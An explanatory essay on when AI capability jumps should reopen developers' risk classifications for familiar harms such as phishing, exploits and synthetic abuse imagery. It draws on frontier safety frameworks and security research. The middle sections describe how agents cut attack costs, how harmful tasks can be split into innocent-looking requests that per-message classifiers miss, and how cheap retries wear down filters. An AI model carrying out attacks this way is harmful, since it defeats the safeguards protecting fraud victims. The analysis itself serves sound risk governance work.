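# When gains in AI capability should reopen the risk classification of a known harm

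## What a risk classification records and when a harm counts as settled

A risk classification is an AI developer's recorded judgement of how serious a harm is, how likely the developer's models make it, and which safeguards the harm calls for. A safeguard is any measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, classifiers (detection programs that score what users ask and what the model answers), monitoring, account bans and limits on who gets access. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic must judge many kinds of harm because one general-purpose model can draft a sales letter, a computer virus or a ransom note.

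Nobody can review that whole range again for every new model, so developers carry many classifications over. A settled harm is one whose classification the developer treats as needing no further review. Reopening means reviewing such a classification afresh, and the result may be stricter, looser or unchanged. A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, under which the developer must reopen a classification. But models keep improving, and now and then a gain in what they can do is large enough to change how people can carry out a long-known harm. A gain of that size is a capability jump.

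### A record for phishing

Phishing is fraud by message. The sender poses as a bank, an employer or a colleague and gets the recipient to hand over a password or a payment. It is much older than language models. The record below is an illustration with invented contents, not any company's document:

1. Small criminal groups send deceptive messages to large numbers of people. Email filters, wary recipients and bank controls stop most of the attempts.
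2. The model can write a convincing phishing message in any major language. So can other models, and so can a competent fraudster with no model at all.
3. The model refuses open requests for phishing text, a classifier catches most of the disguised ones, and staff ban accounts that keep trying.
4. Therefore the harm is moderate, the model adds little to it, and the present safeguards are enough.

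The first statement is a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what now stops them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), which surveys practice at six large developers, describes two ways to build one. Analysts can start with a catastrophe and ask how a model could help bring it about, or start with what a model can do and project how people might misuse it.

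The second statement is a finding about ability. Testers often look for uplift, the measured improvement in a person's ability to do a task when a model helps. What they find depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do through prompts, tools and extra computation. Weak elicitation produces a reassuringly low result that a determined fraudster can later exceed, so OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound in the rules it applies to its gravest risks. The remark about other models and unaided fraudsters concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools, including other models.

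Records for the gravest risks have similar parts. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile a Capabilities Report with the test results and a Safeguards Report. The Safeguards Report lists the measures against each way the harm could occur, and includes evidence of how well they work and an estimate of the remaining risk.

The fourth statement seems to follow from the first three, but it also depends on premises that the invented record leaves out. The first is that the attacker is a person or a small group, short of time. The second is that researching a victim and writing to him personally takes human labour, so only rich targets get that treatment, and any campaign that reaches a great many people must consist of messages that look alike. The third is that the defences receive the evidence they need, because the same text reaches the email filter again and again, and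 the request that reaches the developer's classifier looks like a request for a phishing message. Nobody would have thought to write these premises down, because they described how phishing worked.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the one about labour matters. A personal message is profitable when *p* × *v* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the recipient falls for it, *v* is the average sum the fraudster takes from a victim, and *c* is the cost of preparing the message. Suppose half an hour's work costs $10 and one recipient in fifty is taken in. The fraudster breaks even at $500 a victim, so people with less than that to lose get only crude bulk mail. Now suppose that an agent (an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code runner) does the same research and writing for ten cents. The break-even point falls to $5, and almost anybody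 with a bank account becomes worth a personal message, even though the model's writing is no more persuasive than before.

After this change, the model still writes convincing messages and refuses open requests, the classifier still catches the disguised requests on which the developer tested it, and the usage policy still forbids fraud. But the record's conclusion no longer follows, because the filter relied on repetition and a large campaign no longer has to consist of similar messages. The change may weaken the developer's own classifier even more, because an agent can split the job into requests that don't individually look like phishing, such as one for a summary of somebody's public profile and another for a friendly note to a supplier about a late invoice.

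Developers decide what information a safeguard receives, and they do revise that decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on the protections around a model with strong hacking skills, reports work on helping safeguards take account of context across separate conversations, and wider monitoring context for high-risk users. These measures were for cyberattacks, and the post doesn't show that phishing has changed in the way the illustration describes. A developer who reopened the record might well find that bank controls and better filters had kept pace, in which case the old classification would stand, but for new reasons.

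The record can also include the omitted premises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, commits it to writing down why it accepts a model's remaining risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. For phishing, one such condition might be that the cost of a personal message falls below one dollar. But the commitment covers only the risks that OpenAI classes as systemic, and ordinary fraud is not obviously among them.

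### How the frameworks sort harms

Most of what developers publish about classification concerns a small group of extreme harms. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and limiting the most severe risks of its models. Anthropic and OpenAI published early ones in late 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organisation that first proposed the idea. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require stronger safeguards. The threats METR found most often were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

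OpenAI calls the areas it watches most closely Tracked Categories. In the version of April 2025 there are three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
2. Measurable: it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
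3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, and with the tools of about 2021, nobody could bring about the outcome as described, which includes its scale, its cost and the kind of actor behind it.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy can prevent it once the event has happened.

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. This threshold is high even by government standards. The British National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites for comparison, defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 1,000 deaths or costs tens of billions of pounds.

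A cheap, personalized phishing campaign arguably counts as net new under the fourth criterion, which explicitly covers cost and scale, because nobody in 2021 could write a researched personal letter to a million people for ten cents each. It probably fails the fifth, since people can change passwords and banks can sometimes recover payments. It fails the third on any natural reading because each loss is small, although OpenAI's definition doesn't say whether to add many small losses together. The later *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but requires that the harm come *from a single incident*. The *Preparedness Framework* does cover phishing indirectly. One capability that OpenAI studies but does not yet track is carrying out a long operation such as a cyberattack with no human direction, "including successful social engineering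 attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into giving access, and phishing is the most common example. The framework therefore covers a deceptive email when it is one step in an autonomous attack, but not when a fraudster sends the same email to a pensioner.

Within a Tracked Category, OpenAI sets two thresholds. A model reaches High when its capabilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical when they present a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, High covers a model that removes the bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical covers a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or that devises and executes novel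 attack strategies given only a general goal. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

On 1 September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI classified as Critical. OpenAI reports that in tests by experts, Astra discovered unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the host computer. The company applied the threshold as worded in April 2025, although it had written in the same document that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, had already announced that the framework would change to cover training and deployment together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November,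 describes a safety review before a model may move from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI therefore made its best-known recent classification under the five criteria and the two thresholds, but these may not remain after the revision.

Google DeepMind uses the word "critical" differently. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, defines a critical capability level as one at which a model, without mitigation, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths to such harm, whether or not those paths are new, and sets the level at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels to catch significant risks that may appear at lower levels of capability.

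| Level | Meaning | Example from biology |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Existing routes to severe harm grow | Meaningful help for a novice in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | A new route to severe harm appears | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel agent, or the model completes the whole process without people |
| Google DeepMind, tracked | Significant risk below the critical level | Help for actors of low to medium resources, with a material risk of significant but not severe harm |
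| Google DeepMind, critical | Heightened risk of severe harm | Help for the same actors, with additional expected harm at severe scale |

Google DeepMind's critical level in biology is thus closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. The two companies have also moved in opposite directions on lower levels. OpenAI deleted its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025, saying they played no part in its actual work. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions that September to pick out the threats that need the most rigorous treatment, and seven months later added the tracked levels below its critical ones. So far it has tracked levels only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the risk that a model escapes human control. It has only a critical level for cyberattacks and for harmful manipulation.

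Developers also use different baselines to measure added harm. Google DeepMind's misuse levels compare a model with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's threshold for novices in biology uses the tools available in 2021. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta and Microsoft compare a new model with what is already available, including other AI models. A fixed baseline keeps the standard steady but can hold a careful company to limits that its rivals ignore. With a moving baseline, each model can add a little to what the last one made possible, so the total grows without any model crossing a threshold. The Forum calls this "risk creep". A harm can become settled this way, through a series of correct findings that the latest model changed very little.

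### Harms below the bar

Google DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable, for the dangers its framework covers, if the model reaches neither a tracked nor a critical level. It leaves everything else to Google's wider safety practices. OpenAI also says that its safeguards address many harms that fall below its definition of severe. One of these is persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its framework in 2025 and now handles through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Companies ordinarily handle fraud, harassment and similar harms this way, with a usage policy that forbids the conduct, classifiers that screen for it, and enforcement teams that investigate and close accounts.

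Developers' frameworks differ in which harms they cover. METR found that the framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers child sexual exploitation and malware, and that the chipmaker NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale. OpenAI's two documents also differ, since harmful manipulation is not one of the Tracked Categories in the *Preparedness Framework* but does appear in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. There, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation of its work on the most serious risks, so the difference is deliberate.

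Developers publish much less about when they review the harms below the bar. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey contain provisions for updating the framework, and Google DeepMind reviews its own at least once a year, but these provisions don't require anyone to review the classification of a particular harm, such as phishing. Some teams may do so anyway. Enforcement teams presumably adjust their classifiers as they see new tricks, but a team can do this for years without asking whether the threat model behind a classifier still holds, so a harm can become settled without anyone deciding that it should be.

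People who accept all of this may still disagree on two questions. The first is what counts as a change. The cheap phishing campaign is an old fraud that causes no single catastrophe, but its lower cost brings in new victims and perhaps new fraudsters. Some would reopen the classification for that reason alone. Others would reserve formal review for threats that are both new and severe, because few people can do such reviews well. The second question is what should trigger a review, since different triggers would catch the phishing case at different times. A capability test would catch it if the testers measured whole campaigns rather than single messages. A fixed review date would catch it when that date arrived, and a rule about failed assumptions would catch it only if somebody had recorded what a personal message costs. Observed misuse would trigger a review after the messages had been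 sent.

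## The case for reopening when cost, scale or the attacker changes

People who would reopen a classification over cost alone argue that the seriousness of a harm depends on how many people suffer it and how many can inflict it, and that both numbers depend on what the attack costs. If an attack such as phishing becomes cheap enough, its old classification is wrong even though the crime is not new.

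The economics behind this view come from Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, a paper by security researchers, some of them at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They consider only criminals who want money, and they define the value of an attack roughly as follows:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack

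Suppose, with invented figures, that a criminal group makes $10 from each victim of an attack on some program, and that the attack costs $100,000 to prepare. The group breaks even at 10,000 victims. A program with 5,000 users is safe, however badly written, because the group would lose $50,000 even if every user fell victim. If the cost then drops to $1,000, while the flaw in the program and the loss to each victim stay the same, the group breaks even at 100 victims and could profit by up to $49,000 from the program with 5,000 users.

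The attacker pays the cost in this example only once. In the phishing illustration the attacker paid for each message, which reduces the profit per victim in this formula. Carlini and colleagues argue that the two kinds of cost together forced attackers to choose between sending the same crude letter to millions of people and spending weeks on one bank. Tailoring an attack to each of a million victims would have cost more in labour than it could bring in. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, an essay from two months earlier, Carlini (2025) estimates that the research for one convincing personal message takes a human hours or days. If a model does the work, an attacker can tailor attacks to millions of people, and many people will need precautions that until now only officials, dissidents and the rich have needed.

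Gains in AI capability don't help all attackers equally. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues expected language models to add little for governments, which already have the staff and money. They expected the models to add much more for criminal groups that have the technical skill but are short of both. The same model can therefore raise the marginal risk from one attacker without changing it for another, so a threat model that describes only one of them is incomplete.

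Losses can also be large in total but small for each victim. Carlini thought errors in widely used AI systems could plausibly cause a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people, or a few dollars each. The billion-dollar threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* would miss such a harm because it applies only to single incidents, although the company's "net new" criterion allows for changes in cost and scale.

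### What the experiments found

Carlini and colleagues tested their argument on the Enron archive, about half a million emails to and from 150 employees of the failed energy company. The archive stood in for the contents of computers that a criminal had already broken into, and they searched it for anything worth money. When searching for passwords, they compared language models with an older Google tool that companies use to find confidential data in their files.

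| | Older tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords found | Slightly more than 300 | More than 600 |
| Precision (share of hits that were real passwords) | Just under 70% | Over 95% |
| Cost of searching the archive | $1.50 | About $60 to $100 |

The model found twice as many passwords with far fewer false alarms, but each one cost at least ten cents, compared with half a cent for the older tool. The researchers estimated that the extra expense would be worthwhile if a password was worth more than 40 cents and sorting out the false alarms cost nothing. They warned against reading much into the absolute numbers, because the emails date from about 2002 and people now send fewer passwords by email. The model's advantage was greater in some other languages. When the researchers translated a sample of the documents into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the older tool found only 21 passwords,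 while the model's results varied by about 6% from one language to another.

All this improves an existing method. The next test bears more directly on the claim about breadth and depth. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, each employee's emails separately and asked it to describe everyone that employee corresponded with. The model correctly concluded that one man was having an affair with a colleague. It had compared his emails to his wife about groceries and errands with flirtatious emails to another woman about secret meetings. Blackmail is an old crime, but searching a stranger's whole correspondence for material used to make sense only against a chosen and valuable victim. Here the search cost several thousand dollars for the archive, or a few tens of dollars per employee.

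The paper also examines software that is too obscure for anyone to bother attacking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, and reported flaws in 54 of them. Manual checks confirmed 19, of which three were severe. Excluding those checks, the work cost $270, or $90 for each severe flaw. By comparison, companies with millions of users paid an average reward of $501 for a flaw of the most common type in the study. The paper concludes that attacking such small targets was not yet profitable, and that the same was probably true of every attack it describes.

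In May 2025, the argument was partly a forecast about prices. Carlini and colleagues cited an estimate that the price of a given level of model performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 over three years. Another fall of that size would reduce the cost of the $270 search to between 30 cents and $30. That range is too wide to predict when a particular attack will become profitable, but a developer can check whether it already is by rerunning the attack at current prices.

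The change in ability since then is easier to see. The 2025 paper said that language models were not yet good at finding unknown flaws in popular software, and the models it tested couldn't turn their findings on the extensions into working attacks. By September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into working attacks. The argument about obscure software never depended on such skill, but a model that can build a working attack can also confirm that a flaw is real, which the researchers had to do themselves.

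### How unchanged safeguards lose force

A safeguard can work as well as it did when the developer tested it and still let more harm through if the number of attempts grows. A filter that stops 99% of attempts lets through 100 out of 10,000, but 10,000 out of a million. A developer who tracks only the percentage will not see this increase. To hold the number at 100, the filter would have to stop 99.99% of the million attempts.

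The percentage is also per attempt, but the harm depends on how many attackers eventually succeed. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A person who has to reword a request by hand will usually give up long before that. An agent can keep trying at little cost, so account bans, which end the run of attempts, become much more important.

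Checks on single messages have a different weakness, because the evidence of fraud may appear only when messages are considered together. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one account in 10,000 belongs to a fraudster, and that a certain innocent-looking request is 1.5 times as common among fraudsters as among other users. After one such request, the odds that the user is a fraudster are 1.5 in 10,000, too low to justify blocking it. After twenty different requests like this, if they are independent, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The chance that the user is a fraudster is then roughly one in four, which is high enough to justify a closer look. A classifier that receives one message at a time cannot combine this evidence, however well it performs on each message. Monitoring whole accounts would help, unless the fraudster spreads the requests over several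 accounts or several companies' models.

The steps of an attack can look ordinary, as one of the paper's demonstrations shows. Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack on a customer of an international bank and told a model to transfer $500 through the bank's website. The model made eleven clicks and filled in seven fields, at a cost of $3. Customers do each of these things every day. The real transfer would have failed, because the bank asks for a second confirmation before it pays a new recipient. That safeguard still works because it protects the payment itself and doesn't depend on spotting anything odd in the earlier steps.

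Some obstacles to crime were never designed as safeguards. In March 2025, the American government released 83,741 scanned pages about the assassination of President Kennedy. They contained many people's social security numbers, some handwritten or barely legible. Older software for reading and searching scans identified 142 of the numbers, while a language model found 708. The numbers that the older software missed had been protected mainly because the files were tedious to read. Differences between servers offer similar protection, since a criminal who wants to steal passwords from many web servers has to adapt the method to each server's software. Carlini and colleagues had an agent do this on five differently built servers of their own, and it succeeded on all five, although it failed to complete the restart on one.

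Carlini adds conscience to the list of obstacles. He writes that most people aren't ruthless enough to cheat the elderly out of their savings, and that someone hired to spy on dissidents may refuse or go to the press. A criminal who uses a model needs fewer accomplices, so fewer people might object. Developers train models to refuse such work, which restores some of the obstacle, but only for people who use those models. Carlini and colleagues point out that a developer's monitoring has the same limit, because a criminal can run an openly available model on his own machines.

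Defences built against one method can fail when attackers switch to another. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and holds them until the victim pays, so some programs detect it by watching for software that encrypts many files. An attacker who has a model read the files and then threatens to publish the most embarrassing ones doesn't need to encrypt anything. A developer's records might list both attacks as extortion, with the same safeguard for each.

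### Synthetic intimate and child abuse images

People made fake sexual images of others long before generative AI, first with scissors and later with photo-editing software. Sexual images of children have been illegal for decades, and platforms have an established way to block known ones. An analyst assesses an image, and software reduces it to a short code. Platforms then compare the code of each new upload with a list of known codes, so one assessment can block every later copy.

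A newly generated image isn't a copy of anything, so its code isn't on any list until somebody finds the image and an analyst assesses it. One assessment is enough to deal with nearly all of 1,000 uploads of the same picture, but 1,000 different generated pictures need 1,000 assessments. Matching still catches old material and any synthetic images that people keep sharing after an analyst has listed them. But it took little work because there were few distinct images and many copies of each, which is no longer true when people can generate new ones.

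The best series of figures comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them removed. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 14%. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives a figure of 6,310 for the first half of 2026, which covers still images only. The approximate numbers in the table are calculated from these figures.

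| | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | No figure |
| Still images | About 7,000 | About 4,600 | 6,310 |
| Total | About 7,000 | 8,029 | No figure |

The modest 14% rise combines a fall of about a third in still images in 2025 with an increase in videos from almost none to more than 3,000. A developer who tracked only still images would have had some reason to think the problem was easing, just as models became able to produce realistic video. Still images then rose again, with more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

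These are counts of what one organisation found and assessed, so they also depend on where its analysts looked and what the public sent in. The number of reports of such imagery, as distinct from the number of images, rose by 154% in 2025, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*. The IWF says AI-generated material is still a comparatively small part of the abuse material it deals with. However, Jacques (2026) notes in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* that 65% of the AI-generated videos in 2025 fell into the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of other videos.

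The evidence on who makes the images is mixed. The IWF reports that people without technical expertise can now use a single application to do what used to take several tools, and that a user can adapt a model to depict a particular child in as little as fifteen minutes. Yet the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says many of the images its analysts see are made with powerful hardware and methods that can take months to master. Both accounts may be true, if skilled offenders make much of what reaches the analysts while simple applications bring in people who would never have learned those methods.

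Reports from children give some evidence about less skilled perpetrators. In Britain, under-18s can use a service called Report Remove to have sexual images of themselves blocked. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 397 reports in 2025 that included images the child believed to be fake, and 420 in the first half of 2026. These figures depend on what the children believed and include every kind of image editing, so they don't isolate the effect of AI.

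The European Union reclassified this harm in 2026, when legislators added synthetic intimate and child abuse images to the list of practices banned under its 2024 AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover.

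Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reproduces two conditions under which a provider is in breach. The first is that the system's intended purpose is to make such material. The second applies to general-purpose products. It is met if the system's design, training, capabilities or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of these safeguards.

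The word "capabilities" matters here. An image editor that produces convincing nudes only rarely and by accident may fall outside the second condition. If its next version can reliably produce them on request, the same product may fall under the ban, even though its purpose, terms of use and safeguards haven't changed. A provider can't know whether this has happened without reassessing the harm for each substantially better model.

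European legislators deserve little credit for analyzing costs, though. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a report by Politico, traces the ban to international outrage after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, briefly let users make sexualized images of real people. It also reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, and that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators to enforce the Act. The Commission did at least ask Google, Apple and Meta that day for information about undressing apps on their services, including how they stop minors from downloading them, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. A stricter classification is therefore only a first step toward better protection,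 but without it the Commission would have had no ban to enforce.

### Whether defence gets cheaper too

An objection to reopening is that defenders can buy the same models. If $270 is enough to find 19 flaws in 200 browser extensions, Google or the extensions' developers can find them for the same price and fix them before criminals start looking. Carlini and colleagues themselves suggest that defenders could use models to look for new kinds of attack before criminals try them.

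*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader case for defences outside the model. It follows a harm from the use of an AI system to the first damage and then to wider consequences, and argues that society can intervene at each point. Against personalized phishing, for example, a company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, train employees and warn them of suspicious messages, and keep some false documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less. None of these measures requires restricting a model. As an earlier example of adaptation to a dangerous technology, the paper cites Britain, where road collisions involving pedestrians rose and later fell, and where speed limits and safety campaigns contributed to the fall in deaths.

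A lower cost of attack need not mean more harm if defences improve as fast as attacks, and a developer who looked only at the attacker's side would then be too strict. But a flaw that has been found still has to be fixed. Carlini and colleagues reported every flaw they had confirmed to the extension's developer, and only one developer replied and fixed it. Incentives partly explain this. An attacker needs only one unrepaired program and keeps what he steals. A model can find flaws at the same price for the author of a free extension with 800 users, but the author gains almost nothing by fixing them. Defensive models also add a risk, since an attacker may craft material that misleads them, and users who have come to rely on them may end up less safe than before.

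Defenders have even less to repair when the harm is synthetic intimate images. A better detector helps a platform delete a picture, but classmates of the girl in it may already have seen it. Detection is also getting harder. The IWF reports that offenders often make the images deliberately imperfect to resemble amateur photographs, and that its analysts often recognise them as synthetic only because they know the real victims. In payment fraud, defenders may well gain more than attackers, as the bank's second confirmation suggests. Because the balance between attack and defence differs from one harm to the next, a developer has to examine each harm to find out which side has gained. The objection gives good reason to expect that some reviews will leave a classification unchanged or even loosen it, but it doesn't show that a developer can skip the review.

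Supporters of this view still have to say how large a change in cost justifies reopening a classification. In the earlier example, a fall from $100,000 to $90,000 moves the break-even point from 10,000 victims to 9,000, which seems too small a change to justify it. A fall to $1,000 makes it profitable to attack many small programs that previously had too few users to be worth attacking. A workable rule might be to reopen the classification when an attack becomes profitable against a large group of people who were not worth targeting before, or when a new group of attackers can afford it. Even that rule would reopen many classifications at once, because a model that makes one kind of fraud cheaper tends to make most other kinds cheaper too.

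## The case for reserving review for new and severe threats

If a rule reopened most fraud classifications at once, there would soon be too few people to review them. At OpenAI, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models for the most severe risks, receives the test results for every model the framework covers, and recommends what to do next. When it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve testing by outside experts or experiments in a biology laboratory. The company can't plausibly give every kind of fraud that AI makes cheaper to commit the same treatment as a possible bioweapon. People who would reserve formal review for new and severe threats base their case on this shortage of reviewers, and would leave familiar harms to ordinary safety teams and to the banks, courts and police who already deal with them.

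In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* (2025), Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, argues to legislators that governments should spend most of their effort on "capability leaps". He uses the term for abilities that let malicious people do things that used to be impossible or impractical. His examples include AI help with designing pathogens, and software that finds and exploits unknown flaws without human direction. He contrasts these with "mere intensifications" of familiar problems, and puts deepfakes among them. A deepfake may be more convincing and easier to make than an older fake, but he places both on the same continuum and thinks existing law can largely handle deepfakes with modest adjustments.

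Frazier is writing about Congress, but much of his reasoning carries over to a developer's own records. With what others add to it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Few people can carry out a rigorous risk review, and every review takes them away from another.
2. A review is useful only if testers can say what they are measuring and which result would change the classification.
3. Other institutions already limit the damage from most familiar harms.
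4. A threat that is both new and severe has no such institution to contain it, and may leave no time to build one.
5. Developers should therefore keep formal review for threats of that kind.

Reviewers are scarce, but Frazier worries more about small companies. He argues that broad rules impose legal costs on "boring AI", such as tutoring programs and software for scheduling medical appointments, and that large companies can afford compliance departments while small ones can't. His argument applies less to a large developer reviewing its own phishing record, because that doesn't impose legal costs on anyone else. But the review still takes staff time, and OpenAI says it set a high threshold for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

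The premise about measurement helps explain why developers like thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a rule of the form "if a model can do this, then we must do that" helps a company avoid building safeguards too early or too late. Such a rule needs a clearly defined capability. Testers can check whether a model helps a novice through the steps of making a known pathogen. It is much harder to say which test result would show that a model damages public debate, or how much damage would call for stronger safeguards. The Forum also observes that governments generally acknowledge the extreme risks, whereas views of other risks may vary by culture.

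Most of the reasoning about other institutions comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are computer scientists who expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They argue that whether an ability is harmful depends on context, which a model often lacks. In their version of the phishing case, none of the attacker's tasks is malicious in itself, and only his own program shows how they fit together. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, so a developer who tries to stop phishing at that point will either obstruct honest marketers or miss the criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen email filters, browser warnings, operating systems and staff training. They would concentrate defenses against biological weapons on screening attempts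 to obtain the materials.

The defences outside the model are a good reason to doubt that stricter refusals would do much about phishing. They are a weaker reason to leave the classification alone, because the record's conclusion depends on them and somebody has to check whether they still work. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend measuring the balance between attack and defence in each domain, which a developer can hardly do without re-examining familiar harms.

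Their view of severity also fits poorly with the case for reserving review. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, then mass surveillance, the erosion of social trust and similar slow damage matter far more than the catastrophes at the centre of developers' frameworks. They also don't think that institutions cope equally well everywhere. People can usually trace a self-driving car crash to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still dispute how much harm social media recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. The third premise in the list therefore holds for only some familiar harms, and a developer can't tell which ones from how long the harm has existed.

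### What counts as new

The Frontier Model Forum considers frontier safety frameworks "especially valuable" for risks where the model poses heightened marginal risk, the damage could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to extreme harm, and the effects could be instantaneous or irreversible. A path can be credible even if it is unlikely. Speed matters because a sudden harm may give developers too little warning to react. In June 2025 the Forum saw its members converging on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on advanced cyberattacks, and on autonomous behaviour, but not on persuasion. Autonomous behaviour includes models that act against people's intentions or rapidly improve themselves.

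These features don't exclude every old crime. One of the Forum's own examples of heightened marginal risk is a model that helps unskilled people build chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could build before. OpenAI's "net new" criterion goes further and counts an old outcome as new if nobody could previously cause it at that scale or for that cost. Even Frazier's definition includes things that used to be possible but impractical, such as writing a million researched personal letters.

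Frazier encounters this difficulty in discussing privacy. Privacy law largely assumes that people choose what to disclose and that organisations ask before they collect it. But an AI system may infer a pregnancy from someone's purchases or depression from their writing. It can also combine shopping, travel and social media records to reveal what none of them shows separately, or predict an illness before the person knows about it. Asking for consent doesn't help when people never disclosed the information and may not know it. Frazier considers this a genuine leap, but he grants that reasonable people may see only an old problem made worse. He wants his principle to guide attention without sorting every case rigidly.

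That concession would open many known harms to review. In the test by Carlini and colleagues, a model made this kind of inference when it worked out an affair from an employee's emails. Blackmail is an old crime, but Frazier's reasoning about privacy suggests that searching anyone's correspondence for blackmail material may count as a leap. Deepfakes are then harder to dismiss too, because people who could never have made them before now can. The European Union found it necessary to add a ban on synthetic intimate images to its AI law, although Frazier could fairly answer that one extra ban is the sort of modest adjustment he had in mind.

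The two sides therefore disagree mainly about severity, and less about novelty than their language suggests. Both can accept that a new kind of attacker, or a very large fall in cost, turns an old harm into a new threat. But calling phishing a "familiar" crime doesn't settle whether a developer should add together the many small losses that cheap, personalized phishing causes.

### When a rival's model can already do it

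Low marginal risk is another reason for developers to leave a classification alone when their own model improves. If people can already get the same help elsewhere, a stricter classification inconveniences honest users and may protect nobody. Google DeepMind reasons in its framework that releasing a model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

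This reasoning is sound for one company, but it can go wrong when several companies use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year without AI and 150 if they can use either or both of two equally capable models. Each company can truthfully claim that its model adds nothing, because the other model is available anyway. If both then release without safeguards, there are 50 more attacks a year. This differs from the "risk creep" that the Forum warns about, in which each model adds a little risk.

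OpenAI has a clause meant to account for marginal risk without starting a race to the bottom. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, but only after rigorously confirming that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

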